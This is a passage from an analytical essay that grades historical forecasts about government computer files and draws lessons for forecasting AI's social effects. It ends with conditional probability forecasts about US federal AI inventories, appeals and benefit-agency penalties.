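Westin, in his 1968 scenario, and the promoters of city systems made the opposite mistake and expected too much too soon. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that technology forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late. It also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The critics of government computers fit the finding about experts, since they were usually better at predicting the direction of change than its timing.

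### Who missed institutional drift?

None of the table's four forecasts about drift is wrong on either reading, so it is hard to argue that the whole period missed it. But this result arose partly because people who expected drift published warnings, while people who did not expect it seldom published predictions that a file would keep its original purpose.

The planners of the National Data Center most clearly failed to foresee gradual changes in rules, because they judged the centre by their own intentions. Rand's panels missed such changes for a different reason. Their questionnaires mostly asked when particular events would happen, and gradual change has no obvious date, so an expert could answer every such question well without thinking about it. Westin and Baker could not see rules change in a single round of visits, but they expected organisations to consolidate more records, so they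 missed less than the planners did.

The two American commissions could look at changes over time. The 1973 committee had nearly four decades of the Social Security number's history to draw on, and by 1977 the Privacy Protection Study Commission could also see how oversight under the Privacy Act worked. The French commission looked at agencies' plans as well as their current practice.

But method cannot fully explain why some forecasts succeeded and others failed. Gallagher saw the danger in 1966 without a long inquiry, because he asked how pressure would change the use of a helpful file over the years. Britain's Younger committee held an official inquiry and was not alarmed, though it could not study government. The successful forecasters were alike mainly in asking what later officials would want. A table of 20 forecasts cannot prove this. Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible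 Is Long-range Forecasting?* that even large studies of old forecasts can rarely show which method caused better results, because nobody assigned forecasters to methods at random.

### Averted forecasts and hindsight

Vanston, who runs a forecasting company, writes that the best forecasts often never come true because decision makers act to prevent the predicted outcome. That is a good reason not to judge warnings only by whether they came true, but it could also excuse almost any failed warning. A grader should therefore ask for evidence that somebody was planning what the warning described, and that the people who stopped it were responding to the warning. Gallagher's forecast meets both conditions, but Mowshowitz's forecast of an omniscient government meets neither, because there was no particular plan to stop.

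The centre was never built, so nobody can know whether Gallagher was right to fear it or Carl Kaysen was right to think the dangers unlikely. Canada's labour file gives some support to both men, since it grew as Gallagher feared but no misuse was proven.

A warning can also delay something without stopping it. The French commission's forecast about linked files came true late partly because the commission's advice led to the review that slowed agencies down. Calling that forecast "averted for 20 years" would be as accurate as calling it late, and would lower the lenient score from 13 to 12. The budget office's estimate may also have contributed to its own inaccuracy. According to the Privacy Protection Study Commission, Congress added the act's retrieval test because it was "mindful of the burden" on agencies. If the estimate assumed wider coverage, concern about the cost helped make the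 law cheaper than estimated.

Hindsight affects which forecasts people choose and how they read them. Anyone who now picks 20 forecasts from the 1970s already knows about Robodebt and the internet, and will find Weinberger's sentence about disadvantaged people more striking than readers did in 1973. His warning is hard to prove wrong, because one bad system among thousands would confirm it. Rand's "wide access" is also flexible. Muehlhauser notes that it could have come true in different decades, depending on how many people counted as "wide". Graders can reduce the problem by having someone who does not know the outcome choose the forecasts and write down what would count as failure, but such a person is hard to find for famous events.

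Opponents can more easily agree on how to judge a forecast before anyone knows the outcome. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, propose that rival schools of thought negotiate bets on the questions they disagree about, and keep scorecards that encourage both sides to honour the results. In 1966 Gallagher and Kaysen could have agreed on how many new uses of a statistical file, within how many years, would show that one of them was wrong.

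The table omits developments that none of the main forecasters described, such as companies that earn their money from targeted advertising and benefits offices that use trained models to flag families as suspicious. Counting those omissions as failures would make the period's record look worse, but nobody could say how many to count.

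## What the record implies for forecasting AI's effects on society

Forecasters in the 1960s and 1970s predicted computers better than they predicted how people would use them. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2020s have predicted the technology less accurately than their predecessors did, usually by underestimating it. Their predictions about its social effects are harder to judge, because many cannot be checked until 2030 or later.

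### How recent AI forecasts have done

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with the results. The forecasts came from AI researchers, heads of AI companies, the general public, Todd himself, and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

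Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd expected AI to solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but AI reached 94 per cent by September. The largest miss was in research mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, and OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that even in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one within the year.

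Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and graded his own forecasts. The misses are also not independent. If AI progress speeds up, every forecast based on the old speed will be too low, so ten such misses are closer to one mistake than to ten.

An earlier tournament points to the same conclusion. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 experts and superforecasters, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose outcomes are now known. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it that July. But superforecasters were too optimistic about carbon removal, expecting machines to take 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air in 2024, when the actual figure was about 10,000. Simply extending the current trend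 beat the typical individual forecaster. The institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these short-term questions and their views on long-term risks, so accuracy in forecasting AI benchmarks is a poor reason to trust someone's predictions about society in 2050.

Forecasters have sometimes expected AI to improve faster than it did. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2025 AI would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the best actual score was 74.5 per cent.

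### Capability, use and consequence

A forecast about AI can concern what a system can do, how widely people use it, or what happens to them as a result. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same division, and finds that some apparent disagreement about dates comes from people forecasting different things. It cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median for full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. Part of that 69-year gap may come from the wording of the questions, since rewording a question about the same milestone can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

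The table sorts some forecasts whose target dates have passed. Most come from a survey of 421 people analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The rows on work tasks and on jobs and output come from Todd.

| Type | Forecast | Typical forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Capability | SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
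| Capability | Score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Use | Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Use | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Consequence | Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem, end of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Consequence | Large effects on employment and output by late 2026 | Not expected | None so far |

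Epoch AI's respondents did well on FrontierMath, where Todd and most of his panel guessed much too low. Most of Epoch AI's respondents were early in AI careers, and half expected machines to surpass human workers at everything by 2030. A survey of people who expect fast progress will look accurate when progress is fast. Yet even they underestimated revenue by nearly half and overestimated public concern about threefold. Some of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that a correct one would have raised their forecasts only to about $19 billion. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of use, because a firm can pay for a tool that its staff seldom open.

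The deadlines for the best-known forecasts about jobs have not yet passed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, saw no significant effect on the US labour market by July 2026. That counts against the early end of Amodei's range, but the range runs until 2030.

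When people repeat a forecast of what machines will be able to do, it can turn into a forecast of the consequences, as one older estimate shows. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) cites a well-known study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who projected that 47 per cent of jobs were susceptible to automation in the coming decades. A susceptible job is one that a machine might become able to do. Whether an employer replaces the worker also depends on wages, customers, law and the cost of reorganising, which the 47 per cent figure left out.

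*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic, found that over half of the company's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their present work by 2030, compared with 5 per cent of US workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and much less about how that would affect unemployment. Both could be wrong about the effect. In July 2026, more than 200 economists appealed for urgent study of AI's economic effects because people understood them so poorly (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'We are driving in the fog'*).

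Other social effects are harder still to grade. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. In spring 2026, 68 per cent of its experts and 67 per cent of the public expected AI to make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships over 20 years, compared with 51 per cent of superforecasters, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. There is no agreed way to measure this, so in 2046 all three groups may be able to say they were right. The panel's question about work is much easier to grade. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expected AI to assist with 18 per cent of US work hours in 2030. To get there from 5.7 per cent at the end of 2025, the share would have to grow by about 26 per cent a year.

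Even a forecaster with an excellent technical record has misjudged politics and culture. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a detailed forecast of the next five years. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that he correctly foresaw chatbots, then systems that write notes to themselves, then agents. But he also expected a great surge in AI propaganda, which was milder than he had feared, and an internet divided into ideological blocs, which did not appear. Wise found the same division between technical and social predictions among American forecasters before 1940, and this similarity is the strongest reason to think that the older record is still relevant.

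### What the 1970s can teach a forecaster

Four lessons have reasonable support from the older record, and each depends on a mechanism that could operate again.

A lawful government activity that is limited only by its cost can expand when the cost falls. While the activity is expensive, officials ration it without needing a rule, so nobody writes one. Suppose a benefits office may read claimants' public posts on social media. At half an hour each and $40 an hour, checking a million claimants would cost $20 million, so the office checks a few hundred suspicious cases. If a language model can do each check for five cents, checking all of them would cost $50,000. These figures are invented, but the National Driver Register and the National Security Agency's phone transcription both followed this pattern. Specific prohibitions can still hold after costs fall, as the American tax-confidentiality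 rule of 1976 and the French restrictions on the national number did for years after linking records became affordable, but the benefits office in this example faces no such prohibition.

It also helps to ask what an organisation will want once the tool is cheap. The best clue is what it already does by hand on a small scale. An inspector who reads one tax return in a hundred would probably like to read them all. Weizenbaum got speech recognition right by reasoning this way. The method misses uses that nobody has thought of yet. Rule's theory, for example, did not predict businesses that sold information about people.

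Many small extensions can matter more than one large project, because officials judge each extension by itself while its effects depend on everything already in place. If any two systems can exchange data, 10 systems have 45 possible links and 20 have 190. The official who approves the twentieth system sees one useful proposal, but it adds 19 possible links. The government may never build a central file, so forecasters would do better to count the new data-sharing permissions granted each year than to predict when it will build one.

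Finally, a forecast should cover the law's exceptions as well as its general rules, because agencies with urgent work look for the widest exception. In 1974, the main provisions of the Privacy Act seemed to rule out a program like Project Match, but a reader who noticed the exception for "routine use", and that agencies could declare one for themselves, would have expected something like it.

### Will institutions slow AI down?

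In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building products that use them, and adopting those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades even if methods improve quickly. They also class electricity as a normal technology, so by "normal" they do not mean trivial.

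Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will determine how fast AI affects society. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, allows for one large exception, a discontinuity such as AI improving itself.

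People who expect faster change think such a discontinuity is likely, or that capable enough systems will get round the obstacles. If AI can do the work of a whole office, a new firm can compete with an established one without waiting for it to reorganise. Sarma and colleagues do not endorse a date, but they warn that much of the preparation institutions are planning may come too late if the leaders of some AI laboratories are right and general human-level AI arrives within one to four years.

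Evidence from 2026 on how quickly AI is being adopted is mixed. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than almost anyone forecast, which counts against the claim that adoption is slow. But Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, observed in September that most people still encountered AI mainly as a better search engine or a way to make amusing pictures. Software companies can spend heavily on AI while hospitals and town halls change little.

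The 1970s record gives some support both to forecasts that AI will spread slowly and to forecasts that it will spread quickly. Cities that tried to integrate their departments finished only a small fraction of the planned systems, and around 1980 federal agencies were still using equipment from the mid-1960s. But computer matching went from rare to routine in about eight years. Organisations adopted tools faster when they could use them with what they already had than when they had to reorganise first.

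That distinction weakens the slow view in one respect, because an AI agent that can read untidy documents and operate old software may not need agencies to standardise their files first. The lack of standards was among the most lasting obstacles of the 1970s and 1980s. But the distinction also supports the slow view, because reading files faster did not make prosecutors and courts report the outcomes of arrests.

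The pace of advances in frontier AI may matter less than either side assumes for harms like those in the benefit scandals. Robodebt used only simple arithmetic. A government that adopts AI slowly can still apply a bad method to hundreds of thousands of people, and will have fewer staff who understand the method well enough to object.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is young, people could change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission that in 1908 thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

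Westin warned in 1974 that agencies would soon build systems too costly to alter, which is the second half of this dilemma. The spread of the Social Security number illustrates it. In 1936 officials could have chosen a different number for each programme at almost no cost. By the 1990s tax, welfare, lending and licensing all relied on the same number, and Congress found it easier to remove it from cards than from files.

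The older record includes examples of both early foresight and late control, so it does not support the strong version of the dilemma, in which the first is impossible and the second hopeless. Gallagher saw in 1966 how a statistical file might grow, without having one to study. Canada dismantled its labour file in 2000, and the Netherlands stopped using its risk model in 2020. But these reversals came only after people had been harmed or had raised the alarm, and Robodebt cost the Australian government more to undo than the whole package of measures was expected to save.

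Collingridge recommended putting less effort into prediction and more into keeping decisions easy to correct. He favoured technologies whose mistakes people could detect quickly and repair cheaply. An agency that buys an AI system could follow this advice by keeping some staff who can do the work without it, letting the system's legal permission expire unless someone renews it, and storing the reasons for each decision. All three cost money even while the system works well, so a budget office will be tempted to cut them. A forecaster can ask in which year an agency will no longer be able to switch off its AI system without stopping payments.

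### How far the comparison holds

The lessons above rest on a few cases that people chose knowing how they ended. None of the four forecasts about institutional drift in the graded table was plainly wrong. Even if the four had been picked at random, a type of forecast that avoids being plainly wrong only 47 per cent of the time would produce that result about once in every 20 tries. Because they were picked with hindsight, the result is even weaker evidence that such forecasts are reliable.

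Many systems of the 1970s stored or compared records and left any action to an official. Some time usually passed before anyone acted on a stored error, and sometimes a person noticed it first. AI agents can send letters, change accounts or contact employers themselves. Robodebt and Michigan's unemployment system had already removed much of the delay with simple programs, so they are probably better guides to AI agents than any data bank is.

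Governments in 1970 bought their machines from firms such as IBM, but they held the most important files and often directed the programming. Today a few private companies build the strongest AI models and decide when to change or withdraw them, and an agency may not be able to inspect the model that its decisions depend on. The closest precedent for this control is the influence that software firms had over the federal city programme. The 1970s critics' main omission was private business, and a forecaster who borrows their habits may repeat it.

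AI is also changing faster than the computers of the 1970s did. The Privacy Protection Study Commission took two years to report, and the computers it described changed little in that time. In the spring 2026 survey, the expert panel's median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. The best result when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours. A two-year inquiry into AI would now describe systems that were no longer in use by the time it reported.

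This weakens any lesson that depends on timing. It weakens the lessons about cost and exceptions less, because if costs fall faster, legislators have less time to replace an accidental barrier with a deliberate one.

### Three questions about government AI

Forecasts with no date and no test, such as "AI will make government unaccountable", are the kind that aged badly. Official inventories of AI use make dated, testable forecasts possible. US agencies began publishing lists of their AI uses under a December 2020 order, and a 2022 law requires the lists for five years. The Government Accountability Office found that 11 agencies listed 571 uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, while their uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. At the end of 2024 the government-wide list had more than 1,700 entries, and agencies had marked 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety.

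In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget replaced that label with "high-impact", which applies when an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on someone. Agencies must test such systems, assess and monitor their effects, and offer people human review and an appeal where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in writing, and small pilots can be exempt. The inventories also omit national security systems, and they count systems rather than decisions, so a system is one entry whether it affects ten people or ten million.

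The percentages below are rough judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably differ by 15 points or more.

| Question | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Will the inventory for 2028, published by the end of 2029, list at least twice as many high-impact uses as the one for 2025? | Congress renews the inventory law before it lapses | 65% |
| By the end of 2028, will agencies report a working appeal to a human for at least nine in ten of the high-impact uses that affect individuals? | The April 2025 requirements stay in force | 40% |
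| Between 2027 and 2031, will a court or official auditor find that a federal or state benefit agency penalised at least 10,000 people on a computer's findings that no official had checked? | The 1988 matching law keeps its rule on independent checks | 25% |

Doubling in three years requires growth of only 26 per cent a year, and the 11 agencies' total lists nearly doubled in one year. The first forecast is no higher because agencies decide for themselves whether an output is a "principal basis" for a decision. An agency can keep a system out of the count by saying that its staff only consult it. In the 1980s, the official definition of matching similarly excluded checks on individual applicants.

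The forecast on appeals is below 50% because of the words "where appropriate", and because the boards that Congress created in 1988 to review computer matches hardly ever refused one. I did not set it lower because an agency can meet the question's terms by reporting that an existing appeal route covers its AI system.

The last forecast starts from the base rate of cases as large as Michigan's, the clearest American example. If Michigan's is the only one since the matching law of 1988, such cases have occurred about once in 38 years, which implies a 12 per cent chance of at least one in any five years. Counting only from 2013, when Michigan's system began, gives one in 13 years and a 32 per cent chance. Wider use of AI should raise the chance, but investigators often take years to establish what happened, so some cases that begin before 2031 will come to light too late to count. Michigan's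 system ran while the 1988 law was in force, so the condition offers limited protection.

The original claim will gain some support if agencies' high-impact uses double and more than one in ten of those that affect individuals still have no reported appeal to a human. If the two forecasts are independent, the chance of both coming true is 0.65 × 0.60, or 39 per cent. The true figure is probably a little higher, since rapid growth makes it harder for appeals offices to keep up. A "no" on the last question would be weaker evidence, because it might only mean that nobody investigated.

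To help a legislator, forecasters need to answer each question a second time, assuming the law is not in place. Sarma and colleagues point out that decision-makers learn little from a bare probability about whether their own choices would change it. Suppose the forecast on appeals falls from 40 to 20 per cent if the White House withdraws the 2025 requirements. The 20-point gap would still overstate what the requirements achieve, because an administration that withdrew them would probably care less about appeals anyway. Alexander describes a partial remedy, which is to hold more factors fixed, such as the administration, the budget and the number of appeals staff, and vary only the law. Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but manageable for AI forecasters. AI forecasters already match the best people on ordinary questions, though nobody has yet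 shown that they do as well on these conditional ones.

The condition on the first question also needs its own forecast. If Congress lets the inventory law lapse around the start of 2028 and agencies stop publishing their AI inventories, the question becomes void and the public loses one of its main ways of finding out which decisions involve AI.
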